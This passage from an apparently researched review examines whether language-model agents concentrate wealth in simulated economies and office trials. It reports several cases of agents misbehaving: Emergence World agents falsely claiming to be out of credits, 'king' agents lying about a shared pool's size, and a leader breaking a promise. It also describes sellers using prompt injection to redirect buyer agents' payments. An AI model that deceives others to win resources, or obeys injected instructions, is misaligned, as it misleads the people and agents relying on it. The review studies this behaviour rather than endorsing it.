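Wealth can also lead to education, because lessons cost 200 coins an hour. Some of the characters' ambition comes from the players. Fan and colleagues noticed in the logs that characters in high-status jobs had often received early instructions to study before working, though they add that this doesn't prove the instructions were responsible.

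A smaller controlled experiment shows that planning software can change how much an agent accumulates. Fan and colleagues started groups of 80 agents with no money and told them all to earn and study as much as possible. Agents with the full planner reached an average net worth of about 240,000 coins, compared with 164,000 for agents whose planner could pursue only one line of activity at a time. Both groups had the same goal, so the difference came from how well the agents pursued it.

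One would have to run the same world with jobs open to everyone, or assigned by lottery, to learn how much the jobs' education requirements contribute to educated characters' lead. If those characters still came out far ahead, the requirements would matter less than they seem to.

### Starting from three credits each

Emergence AI gave each of the ten agents in Emergence World 3 credits, so there is no inequality at the start. Agents need credits to recharge their energy, and they die if it runs out. At regular intervals they present their recent achievements and vote on who deserves a grant of new credits. As a group, they therefore hold an allocation right, the power to decide who gets a scarce resource. Individual agents can also give credits away or steal up to 10 at a time, although theft is illegal.

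Five versions of the world ran for 15 days. One used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for every agent, one used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the fifth mixed all four models. All the agents in the Grok-only and GPT-only worlds died, so those worlds have no final distribution.

| World | Survivors | Final Gini | Highest possible Gini | Credits given per agent per day |
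|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Gemini | 10 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 4.44 |

Unlike in Pokhara, all of this inequality developed during the run. The mixed world was much more unequal than the others once its size is taken into account, though its Gini was only slightly higher. By the ordinary formula, a Gini of 0.59 among three agents means that the richest held about nine tenths of the credits. The mixed world also had by far the most giving, so a high rate of transfers did not coincide with equality.

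These figures are weak evidence for ranking the models, because Emergence AI reports one representative run per world and warns that a change in one agent's holdings can shift the Gini materially. The agents' assigned roles also make the models harder to compare. On the first day, the Claude agents approved a tax that redistributed credits from inactive residents. The agent that proposed it had been instructed in its role description to push for taxes and redistribution, so the tax may not reflect a spontaneous preference for redistribution.

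The most direct evidence about whether agents want more than they need comes from comparing what they said with the credit ledger. Emergence AI confirmed 32 messages in which agents claimed to have no credits, or to be about to shut down, while holding unspent credits. Eighteen came from the Claude world, where no agent committed theft or violence. The same lie told to five agents counted as five messages, so there were fewer than 32 separate lies.

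One agent in the Grok world announced that it was dying and asked for a credit when it already had about 15, none of which it ever used to recharge. This went far beyond keeping a sensible reserve. However, the agent's role was to run social experiments on other agents, including trust tests, so the lie may have been one of those experiments.

Emergence AI also had a language model search all 70,489 logged actions for hoarding, and it found none. This result is not evidence that hoarding was absent, because the model received the actions in batches of 50, too few to reveal a stockpile building up over days. Emergence AI itself considers the measure unreliable.

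### Hoarding, persistence and compounding

The Pokhara agents kept nearly all of a gift, but this doesn't show that they were disposed to hoard, because an agent that never looked at its balance would have kept all of it. The economic actions that Regmi and colleagues name are buying food, setting prices, starting shifts and paying other agents, which gives an agent few obvious uses for an extra 5,000 rupees. Stronger evidence of hoarding would be rich agents taking extra shifts, or choosing to keep the cash over something that would have helped with their goals.

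Pokhara provides solid evidence of persistence over two weeks and reasonable evidence that it weakens by week 12. The other two worlds provide no such evidence. Fan and colleagues write of "persistent strata" in AIvilization, but their wealth figures compare different characters with one another rather than the same characters over time. The gap between cleaners and chief executives would be the same even if most of today's cleaners became executives next month. Emergence AI reports how credits were distributed at the end, but not how long the leaders had been ahead.

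The cash gift in Pokhara was assigned at random, so it can also be used to test for compounding. After 13 days the recipients had kept about 4,835 rupees of their gain and had spent 200 more than the others. These add up to 5,035 rupees, almost exactly the original gift, so the recipients earned almost nothing extra and cash did not compound in this town over that period. Business accounts might have compounded, since they can grow without showing up in an agent's own balance, and 13 days would be too short to reveal a slow return.

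AIvilization's rules let wealth raise income, most clearly through housing. An hour of work uses 20 units of energy. In the lowest class of housing, a character recovers 10 units per hour of sleep, so it must sleep two hours for each hour worked and can work about 8 hours a day. In the highest class, it recovers 50 units per hour and can work about 17 hours a day. A character in the highest class can therefore earn about twice as much in the same job as one in the lowest, and can spend part of the extra income on lessons that lead to a better job.

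This advantage is limited, because there are only five classes of housing and a character in the top class gains no further advantage from more coins. Moving up also takes only small amounts of ore or metal, so poor characters who know what to do are not held back for long. We don't know how much such advantages contributed to the fortunes in AIvilization, because Fan and colleagues' controlled trials changed only the planning software.

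## Controlled comparisons: do the agents or the rules produce the concentration?

AIvilization has strict requirements for its best jobs, and many of its players tell their characters to study. Researchers can't separate the effects of the two using its records, but they could if they were able to run a world repeatedly. They could keep the agents, their endowments and their instructions the same and change a single rule, such as who assigns the work. Or they could keep the rules and change the agents, as Regmi and colleagues did when they swapped the language model in their Pokhara town, and as Anthropic has done with unequal models trading real goods.

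The effect of changing a rule is usually easier to interpret than the effect of changing the agents, because a researcher can change one line of code and know exactly what is different. Replacing one language model with another changes the agents' skill, knowledge, caution and any tendency to accumulate at the same time. If concentration then differs, the agents matter, but the comparison doesn't show which of their traits is responsible.

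### Traders that bid at random

Economists used very simple baseline agents long before language models existed. Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in a laboratory market with "zero-intelligence" programs that submitted random bids and asks. The market was a double auction, in which buyers name bids, sellers name asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask.

Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the trading strategy took one line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and the good's value to it. These limits stopped the traders from making a loss, but they otherwise had no goal, memory or ability to learn.

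Allocative efficiency, the usual measure of such a market, is the traders' total gains as a percentage of the largest possible gains. If a buyer values a good at $100 and a seller can supply it for $40, a trade at any price in between creates a total gain of $60. Twelve random traders reached an efficiency of about 99 per cent, practically the same as students did in the same market. The random traders' prices varied more but still settled near the level economic theory predicts.

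Efficiency is high largely because the traders get many chances to trade. Suppose a seller with a cost of 0 and a buyer with a value of 1 both name random prices between 0 and 1. The bid at least matches the asking price half the time, so the expected efficiency of a single round is 50 per cent. If they try again after every failure, the chance that they have traded is 75 per cent after two rounds and 97 per cent after five. In a larger market, a buyer who values the good less might get it before one who values it more. The loss of efficiency is limited because low-value buyers can only bid low amounts and the auction favours high bids. In Sunder's simple model, expected efficiency never falls below about 81 per cent.

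Ladley (2012) explains in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* that running agents without a strategy shows what the market mechanism does alone, and so what the traders' behaviour adds. Without that comparison, a reader might have credited the 99 per cent to shrewd trading. The same reasoning applies to inequality. If random agents in some world reach a Gini coefficient of 0.50 and language models reach 0.55, the models' strategies need to explain only the difference of 0.05.

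Gode and Sunder's result is about efficiency, however, which Sunder points out does not measure how the participants share the gains. In the example above, a price of $95 gives the seller $55 and the buyer $5, and efficiency is still 100 per cent. *Zero is Not Enough* adds that random traders' average prices can be far from the theoretical level when supply and demand are asymmetric, and concludes that Gode and Sunder's results partly reflect their choice of set-up. Prices determine how buyers and sellers divide the gains, so this objection matters more for inequality than for efficiency. Researchers therefore have to run baseline agents in the world they are studying, because a baseline from a different market could mislead them.

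### The same election with and without power

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, changed a rule about who controls the work that earns energy. They ran 24 worlds of six identical agents each, half on GPT models and half on DeepSeek models, for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, and was permanently out when it reached zero. New energy came only from three computer-security puzzles a day, which earned 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program checked the answers. Agents could send messages, vote, run for office and give energy away.

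In six of the worlds, the elected leader decided who got the three puzzles, and so held an allocation right. In another six, the agents held the same elections, but the winner had no power and the program assigned the puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang compared the two groups with this index of inequality:

D = (1/T) × Σ [0.5 × G_A(t) + 0.5 × G_E(t)]

G_A(t) is the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each agent had received by day t, G_E(t) is the Gini coefficient of energy at the end of that day, and T is the number of days. Agents that have dropped out stay in the calculation with zero energy.

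The index was 0.085 higher when the leader had real power. The effect was 0.122 for GPT and 0.047 for DeepSeek, and it stayed positive whichever single world Zhang and Shang left out. With three worlds of each type per model family, 10 of the 400 ways to label the worlds as having a powerful or a powerless leader would give a difference at least as large, so the exact p-value was 0.025. This only just met the limit Zhang and Shang had set in advance.

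Nearly nine tenths of the increase came from energy, with the energy Gini rising by 0.149 and the task Gini by only 0.020. Leaders with power favoured themselves, assigning themselves tasks at a rate 29 percentage points higher than under random assignment. This barely changed the overall distribution of work, perhaps because several agents held office over time and because handing out a few puzzles at random is also uneven.

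The energy Gini is hard to interpret because so many agents dropped out. If six agents hold equal amounts and one falls to zero, the Gini rises from 0 to 0.17, more than the whole effect. Agents in these 12 worlds survived for 11 days on average, about as long as their starting energy alone would have lasted, and solved only 62 puzzles in total. The index therefore seems to reflect which agents lasted longest more than which became rich.

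Giving the leader power also shortened the longest time any agent went without work, from an average of 5.7 days to 4.2, and reduced the number of days when nobody received the puzzles. A rule can thus raise measured inequality while making the longest exclusions shorter.

Power also gave agents something to trade. Candidates who could win real power made ten promises of work in return for support, while candidates for the powerless office made none. Three of these trades of votes for work went through. One leader promised a task to a supporter, gave all three tasks to others, and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it."

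### Removing the survival story

The survival worlds left open whether agents gather and share out of habit or because the prompt resembles a survival story. Zhang and Shang's remaining 12 worlds bear on this question. In four of them, they removed the instruction to survive but kept the energy costs. Agents rescued others that were about to run out of energy roughly as often as before, and all six agents still dropped out in every world. In another four, they replaced the political terms with neutral symbols, and agents still competed for office. These results somewhat favour the habit explanation, though agents could still see that they would stop at zero energy.

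In the last four worlds, energy was symbolic, meaning that agents could still see and transfer their balances but running out had no consequences. Transfers fell from 41 in the matching ordinary worlds to 1, and rescues from 12 to none. Nearly all of this drop came from the GPT worlds, because the DeepSeek agents had made hardly any transfers even in the ordinary worlds.

The agents kept competing for work even though the pay no longer had any use. There were 89 contested elections, 36 promises of tasks and five exchanges of votes for work. The longest exclusion grew by 3.75 days, and work went more often to agents that had already received more of it. Some of this is a side effect of every agent surviving, since there were always agents to leave out and more days to leave them out.

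This is the closest the experiment comes to showing agents taking more than they need. But a language model may well treat solving puzzles as its job, whether or not the pay is useful to it. In that case, the agents were competing to do their task, which doesn't require an acquisitive disposition.

### One market under five rules

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) compared five trading rules while keeping the traders and payoffs the same. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could supply it at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade once per period. The best outcome is three trades, with a total gain of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. Four language models each played ten markets of five periods under each rule.

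In a call market, all agents submit sealed prices and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. With posted offers, sellers name prices and each buyer picks one or passes. Posted bids reverse these roles. In the continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and can accept a standing offer or make their own. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random and each side names one price.

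| Rule | Efficiency | Trades per period | Buyers' share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 2.55 | less than half |
| Posted offers | 66.5% | 1.52 | 83.7% |
| Posted bids | 66.2% | 1.41 | 14.3% |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 2.42 | less than half |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 1.91 | about half |

Buyers took 83.7 per cent of the gains when sellers set the prices (a posted-offer market), but 14.3 per cent when buyers set them. Whichever side had to post prices made attractive offers so that someone would accept them, and the other side benefited. An observer who saw only the posted-offer market might wrongly attribute the buyers' large share to their greed or to the sellers' generosity.

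The agents' assigned values and costs also contribute to the concentration. If the market worked perfectly and every trade took place at 67.5, the middle of the range where supply meets demand, the Gini coefficient of the eight agents' gains would still be 0.53. Chupilkin gave some agents much better values or costs than others, and two agents couldn't trade at a profit at that price.

In bilateral bargaining, random pairing sometimes matches a buyer with a seller whose cost exceeds the buyer's value, so expected efficiency would be only 84 per cent even if every profitable pair traded. The pairing rule therefore accounts for about 16 points of the shortfall, and the agents' prices account for the other 28. Traders who bid randomly between 0 and their value and asked randomly between their cost and 100 would do much worse than the language models, reaching only about 18 per cent. Strategy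 matters a good deal here because each pair has one chance to agree, whereas Gode and Sunder's traders could keep trying.

The effect of a rule also depended on the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 100 per cent efficiency in the call market but 35.2 per cent in the continuous double auction, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 63.8 per cent in the call market and 81.4 per cent in the double auction. Neither model was the better trader in both markets. The experiment is less informative about lasting wealth, because values and costs were the same in every period and agents could not invest their gains.

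### One agent with a right to the whole pool

A rule can also let a single agent take everything. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts a laboratory experiment in which four people share a pool of $120. In Borah's version, the players are copies of one language model and the game lasts up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave in the pool doubles after each round, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends.

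In the basic game, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In another version, a "boss" sees what the others have taken before choosing but has the same limit. In a third version, a "king" also moves last but can take everything that remains. Adding a boss therefore changes the order of play and what one agent knows, and replacing the boss with a king removes that agent's limit.

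An agent that takes z dollars from a pool in which R dollars then remain receives

π = z/3 + R/4

If the others have left $60, a king who takes it all earns 20 and ends the game, while a king who takes nothing earns 15 and the pool returns to $120. Purely selfish kings who planned ahead would usually hold back until the last round. In successful runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did this, taking little at first and a large share at the end.

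| Model | Rounds survived, equal agents | Rounds survived, with a king | King's share of what others left | Payoff Gini, with a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 30% | 0.04 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 7.2 | 42% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 38% | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 2.0 | 40% | 0.15 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 1.2 | 90% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 1.0 | 96% | 0.35 |

Averaged over the 11 models Borah tested, the proportion of games that lasted 12 rounds fell by 34.5 per cent with a boss and 72.7 per cent with a king. It fell by 87.3 per cent when the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. Kings gave a false figure in 94 per cent of those rounds.

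Giving one agent power over the others made the shared pool collapse far more reliably than it made one agent rich. With GPT-5, the pool collapsed after about four rounds, but the Gini coefficient of the payoffs was only 0.05, partly because every agent receives an equal share of whatever remains in the pool. The king's subordinates sometimes contributed to the collapse too. With o4-mini, the three subordinate agents took more than a sustainable share in every round.

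The differences between models are the best evidence in these studies that the agents matter. Given the same right to take everything, GPT-4o took 30 per cent of what was left and GPT-4o-mini took 96 per cent. The word "king" does not seem to explain the gap, because the two models took 30.0 and 98.3 per cent when Borah called the roles "Agent D" and "Agent A" instead. Each figure comes from only five runs, but the gap is too wide and consistent to be chance.

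The 19 human kings in the original experiment took $18.16 on average, compared with $17.40 for GPT-4o and $72.60 for GPT-4o-mini in the first round. The human game had only one round, so people had less reason to hold back than the models did, which makes GPT-4o-mini's behaviour look more extreme.

It is less clear that greed is the trait responsible. GPT-4o-mini's reasoning often mentions maximising its payoff, but taking almost everything in the first round is a bad way to maximise it. Borah argues that poor reasoning is not the main cause, since every model chose the sustainable strategy in at least 92 per cent of separate test questions. But a model can answer a question correctly and still fail to apply the answer during a game. The prompt also contained the payoff formula, so agents had a score to pursue, and the experiment doesn't show how much they would take without one.

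### Popularity without greed

Concentration can also arise among things that have no disposition, such as the songs in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. That study repeated the Music Lab, an experiment with human listeners, using newly generated songs and 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent looked at the titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

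Each model supplied the agents for 17 separate worlds. In one, agents could not see one another's choices. In eight, they saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and in another eight, the songs were also sorted by popularity, with the most popular at the top. Showing the counts raised the mean Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares from 0.446 to 0.706, and sorting the list as well raised it to 0.794.

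An early lead often decided which songs became popular. In the worlds with ordered lists, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models. The extreme case was Google's small Gemma 3 4B, where later popularity had a correlation of 0.998 with early choices and only 0.118 with independent appeal. Early leads compounded because recommendations brought in more recommendations, and a different song could win each time the world was restarted.

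People herded too. In the original experiment, which used audio and counted downloads, the Gini rose by 0.153 and 0.311 in the two conditions, compared with 0.260 and 0.348 for the language models. But human choices drifted back towards the songs with more independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds, whereas the language models showed no consistent correction. Models with reasoning turned on herded less, as did more capable models in general, so the effect may be weaker in the newest systems.

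Popularity in the experiment is not wealth, because a song cannot spend its recommendations and no agent gained or lost anything. But popularity becomes income if sellers earn money each time an agent recommends or buys their product. If each song belonged to a different owner and earned one coin per recommendation, the owners' income would have the same Gini as the market shares, 0.794 with ordered lists. If owners could spend that income on advertising or better placement, they could turn it into more recommendations. The experiment demonstrates that popularity compounds, but it did not test whether popularity produces income or whether that income buys more popularity.

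### Which seller gets the sale

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated market in which assistant agents shopped for up to 100 customers and service agents sold for up to 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent searched for a business, asked about prices and amenities, received proposals and paid for one. A purchase counted as a success only if it included everything the customer had asked for.

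The better models chose more profitably for their customers than they would have by picking at random among restaurants with the right menu or by picking the cheapest. But they strongly favoured whichever seller answered first. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* summary reports that, when agents received three proposals, GPT-4o took the first every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93.3 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86.7 per cent, while random choice would give 33 per cent. The models' figures are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 decisions per model, but a bias this large is hard to miss even in a small sample.

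Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. If buyers chose at Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates and one of three equally good restaurants always answered first, that restaurant would make 93 per cent of the sales, even if its agent were no greedier than the others. The Gini among the three would be 0.62 out of a possible 0.67.

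Dishonest sellers could also redirect sales. Their tactics included fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and prompt injection, in which a seller hides instructions for the buyer's agent in its own description. GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent every payment to the dishonest seller when it used prompt injection, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the tactics. The dishonest seller's share of sales therefore depended on which model its customers used.

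These results show how sales can concentrate, but not whether the concentration would last. Microsoft describes the market as static. A business could not spend its revenue on a faster agent, and customers did not learn from disappointing purchases. Such learning might have weakened the advantage over time.

What agents know about each other also affects who gains. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in bargaining, trading and auctions. The researchers kept the rules and models fixed and varied how much each agent learned about the other side's values and costs. In their main experiments, every agent in a market ran on the same model and had instructions to maximise its own gains.

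In one bargaining game, a buyer and a seller exchanged only two messages, an offer and a reply. When GPT-5.1 agents knew only whether a profitable deal was possible, sellers who made the offer got 68.8 per cent of the gains. When both sides knew the exact value and cost, sellers who made the offer got 97.3 per cent, while sellers who replied got 0.4 per cent. The agents were copies of one model with the same goal, so the difference depended on who spoke first. Allowing six messages reduced the gap, with sellers getting 74.5 per cent when they spoke first and 32.6 per cent when they spoke second.

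The effect of more information varied. When agents traded several resources, exact information raised the total gains of Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent of the maximum, with both sides benefiting, but lowered those of GPT-6 Sol agents from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent. In markets that gave one side more room to exploit the other, that side gained 11.1 points while its partner lost 22.5. In the auctions, sellers running on Claude Opus 5.5 used exact information to ask for more while buyers offered less, and so many trades failed that total gains fell from 94.6 to 64.1 per cent.

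### The causes isolated so far

These experiments isolate several rules that can change who gets what among copies of the same model: an allocation right, the method of exchange, the order of play, visible popularity and knowledge of the other side's limits. The evidence is strongest for visible popularity, which raised inequality for nearly every model in repeated worlds. It is weaker for allocation rights because it comes from only 12 short-lived worlds and uses an index that depends heavily on when agents drop out.

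The choice of model matters too, most clearly in how much Borah's kings took. But no study in this group varied the agents' disposition to acquire resources by known amounts. Two earlier experiments come closer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues varied the share of agents prompted to value power, but they did not measure how much those agents took beyond their needs. Foguelman and colleagues controlled how much Sugarscape agents harvested beyond their needs, but those agents followed fixed rules and had no disposition of their own to discover.

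A direct test would use versions of one model that take, say, 0, 5 and 20 per cent more than a task requires. Researchers would need to confirm those amounts in a separate test, because prompting for slight greed may produce none or a great deal. They would then run each version in the same world, with the same endowments, alongside random baseline agents.

Such a test would need many more worlds than Zhang and Shang used, because a slight tendency to hoard could easily have a smaller effect than control over all the paid work. They had six worlds per condition, and an effect of 0.085 only just met their standard. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of worlds, so detecting an effect half that size with the same confidence would take about 24 worlds per condition.

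## Trials with real goods, money and public platforms

Language-model agents have also haggled over real snowboards, run an office shop and traded cryptocurrency with real money. In most of these trials, a person or company owned the agent's gains and bore its losses. But the trials were short, and several took place among staff of the company that makes the agents, so they provide less evidence about accumulation than their real stakes might suggest.

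### Haggling over colleagues' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market in the company's San Francisco office in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees took part, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them briefly about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Their answers became the agents' instructions. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting their owners. Afterwards, the employees handed over the goods they had sold, and Anthropic gave each person a gift card for $100 plus their sales minus their purchases.

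Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The table gives Anthropic's main estimates. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model or instruction had no effect.

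| Comparison | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed, Opus user against Haiku user | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold, Opus seller | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, Opus seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, Opus buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sold, aggressive seller | 5.2 points higher | 0.43 |
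| Price paid, aggressive buyer | $0.56 higher | 0.778 |

The median price was $12 and the mean $20.05, so an edge of about $2.50 is substantial. The two extra deals are also a large advantage, since the average participant in the real market took part in only about 5.4 deals. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

Anthropic assigned the models at random, which makes the comparison fairly strong, but the price estimates cover only items that sold. If Opus was also better at finding good opportunities, the estimates may overstate its skill at haggling. The raw averages are even less reliable, because much of the gap between them probably reflects different goods. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap of $5.55 is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic found when comparing the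 same items.

The real market had no Haiku agents, so no participant really got a worse deal because of a weaker model. All the evidence of unequal outcomes comes from markets whose goods never changed hands. This weakens the evidence less than it might, because participants didn't know which market would count when they gave their instructions, so they had reason to take them seriously.

Participants didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

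Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but most of that difference disappeared after accounting for their initial asking prices, which were about $26 higher. Still, the evidence that instructions don't matter is weaker than the evidence that the model does, because participants chose their own instructions. The estimated effect of instructions on the chance of a sale, 5.2 percentage points, is also nearly as large as the model's 6.6. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out zero.

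Two purchases that look acquisitive have simpler explanations. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, because it had too little information about what he owned. Another bought 19 ping-pong balls as a gift for itself after its owner told it to buy itself something for under $5.

### When an advantage adds up and when it compounds

Suppose someone makes three sales and three purchases a week. By Anthropic's estimates, Opus would leave them 3 × $2.68 + 3 × $2.45 = $15.39 better off each week than Haiku. The lead would grow by the same amount every week, regardless of its size, and reach $153.90 after ten weeks.

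The lead compounds only if the winner can use the winnings to raise later winnings, such as by buying a better agent, making more trades or getting better terms. For example, suppose a trader starts with $100 and repeatedly buys and resells an item, gaining $2.45 + $2.68 = $5.13 each time over a rival who breaks even. The middle column below shows the result if the trader always deals in one item, and the last column shows the result if the trader reinvests everything and the volume of trade grows with the capital, so that each round trip adds 5.13 per cent.

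| Round trips | Lead when trading one item | Lead when reinvesting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.13 | $5.13 |
| 10 | $51.30 | $64.92 |
| 50 | $256.50 | $1,119.92 |
| 100 | $513.00 | $14,782 |

The last column assumes that the trader can always find more goods at the same margin, which would soon fail in an office with about 500 items for sale. Project Deal also left no way for gains to compound. Anthropic fixed the budgets and assigned the models at random, so participants couldn't use their winnings to buy a better agent, and the market closed after a week. Participants sold their own belongings rather than building up stock to resell. Even without the other limits, a week would have been too short to distinguish the two patterns, which differ by less than $14 after ten round trips.

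Armando Roggio, a commentator at Practical Ecommerce, writes that small price disadvantages could "compound" over thousands of transactions. By the definition used here, they would only add up. A merchant who overpays by $2.45 on each of 5,000 purchases loses $12,250, but the overpayment is the same on the last purchase as on the first. The loss would compound if it left the merchant unable to afford stock, or if a competitor used its savings to expand.

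Buying a better agent would compound a trader's gains in a more limited way. A trader who already has the best model on sale can't spend further winnings on a better one, and the advantage disappears when everyone else has the same model.

### Swapping books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy.

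Anthropic also asked participants to rank ten books and compared each ranking with the one the participant's agent made after the chat. The agents put 61 per cent of pairs of books in the same order as their owners, where guessing would average 50 per cent. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but the agents still lacked much information about what their owners wanted, and this held the market back more than poor trading did.

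Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The design is better than Project Deal's because Anthropic varied the instructions itself instead of relying on what participants happened to choose. Instructions may still have an effect, and stronger or stranger ones than Anthropic tried might matter more. Both trials also drew on Anthropic's staff and set the company's own agents against one another.

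Project Swap can show whose agent gets the better book, but it provides hardly any evidence about accumulation. If everyone arrives with one book and leaves with one, even a skilled agent can't get its owner more books than anyone else.

### An office shop that lost money, then made some

Project Vend comes closest to testing whether an agent keeps and grows capital. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shop.

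Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net value, and gave other items away. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95. After a customer pointed out that nearly everyone qualified for its 25 per cent staff discount, it announced a plan to end discount codes but resumed them within days.

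An agent with a strong urge to acquire resources would have accepted the $100 offer, especially since making money was part of its job. Some of the losses came from incompetence, such as when Claudius told customers for a time to pay into an account it had made up. But it also gave discounts to almost anyone who pressed for one, and Anthropic suspects that training it to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please. This is some evidence against the idea that language models hoard by default, though the test was unusually harsh because many customers enjoyed trying to trick it.

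Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared in the second phase, after the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius also got new tools that, for instance, let it always see what it had paid for an item and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic prompted it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and counts this among the most effective changes. Meanwhile, the staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Because these changes overlapped, the improvement can't be credited to the newer models alone.

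Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which told it to "Build the empire" and demanded margins of at least 50 per cent. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash's ambitious talk was a poor guide to its behaviour, as in the survival worlds. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credit.

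By the end of the phase, the business had a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic decided to open the new sites because staff there wanted them, so the expansion does not show capital growing through reinvestment. Andon Labs bought the laser engraver that made it much easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit. People chose both investments, which could raise the shop's later income. Claudius could not make payments directly and had to go through a human for every purchase.

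Project Vend therefore shows that an agent with better tools and supervision can stop losing its owner's money. The trial can't show whether the agent would reinvest profits if it controlled them, or keep growing the business after meeting its owner's needs. There was also no competing shop, so the trial couldn't show whether an early lead in capital would have helped the agent take customers from a rival.

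### Equal stakes in live markets

Trading contests start every model with the same sum and produce a clear final balance. In Alpha Arena, the research firm Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each on 18 October 2025 and let them trade for 17 days. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that the models could bet on rises or falls in six cryptocurrencies, hold their positions or close them. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances that Nof1's founder posted.

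| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

The exact figures are uncertain. ForkLog notes that the contest's website showed worse results, and Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62 per cent.

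According to the founder's figures, the Gini coefficient rose from 0 to 0.24 in 17 days, or to 0.28 after correcting for the small group. The inequality came mostly from losses. The six accounts shrank from a combined $60,000 to $42,298. The winner gained only $2,231, but its share of the total rose from 17 to 29 per cent.

Luck alone can produce a gap like this. Suppose a large group of traders each bet a fifth of their account on a fair coin flip, six times in a row. Those who win every flip end with about three times their starting money, those who lose every flip end with about a quarter of it, and the Gini coefficient for the whole group is 0.27. Alpha Arena ran this contest only once, so its ranking is weak evidence that Qwen was the better trader. DeepSeek's lead also didn't last. According to ForkLog, it was more than $13,000 in profit at one point but finished only $489 ahead.

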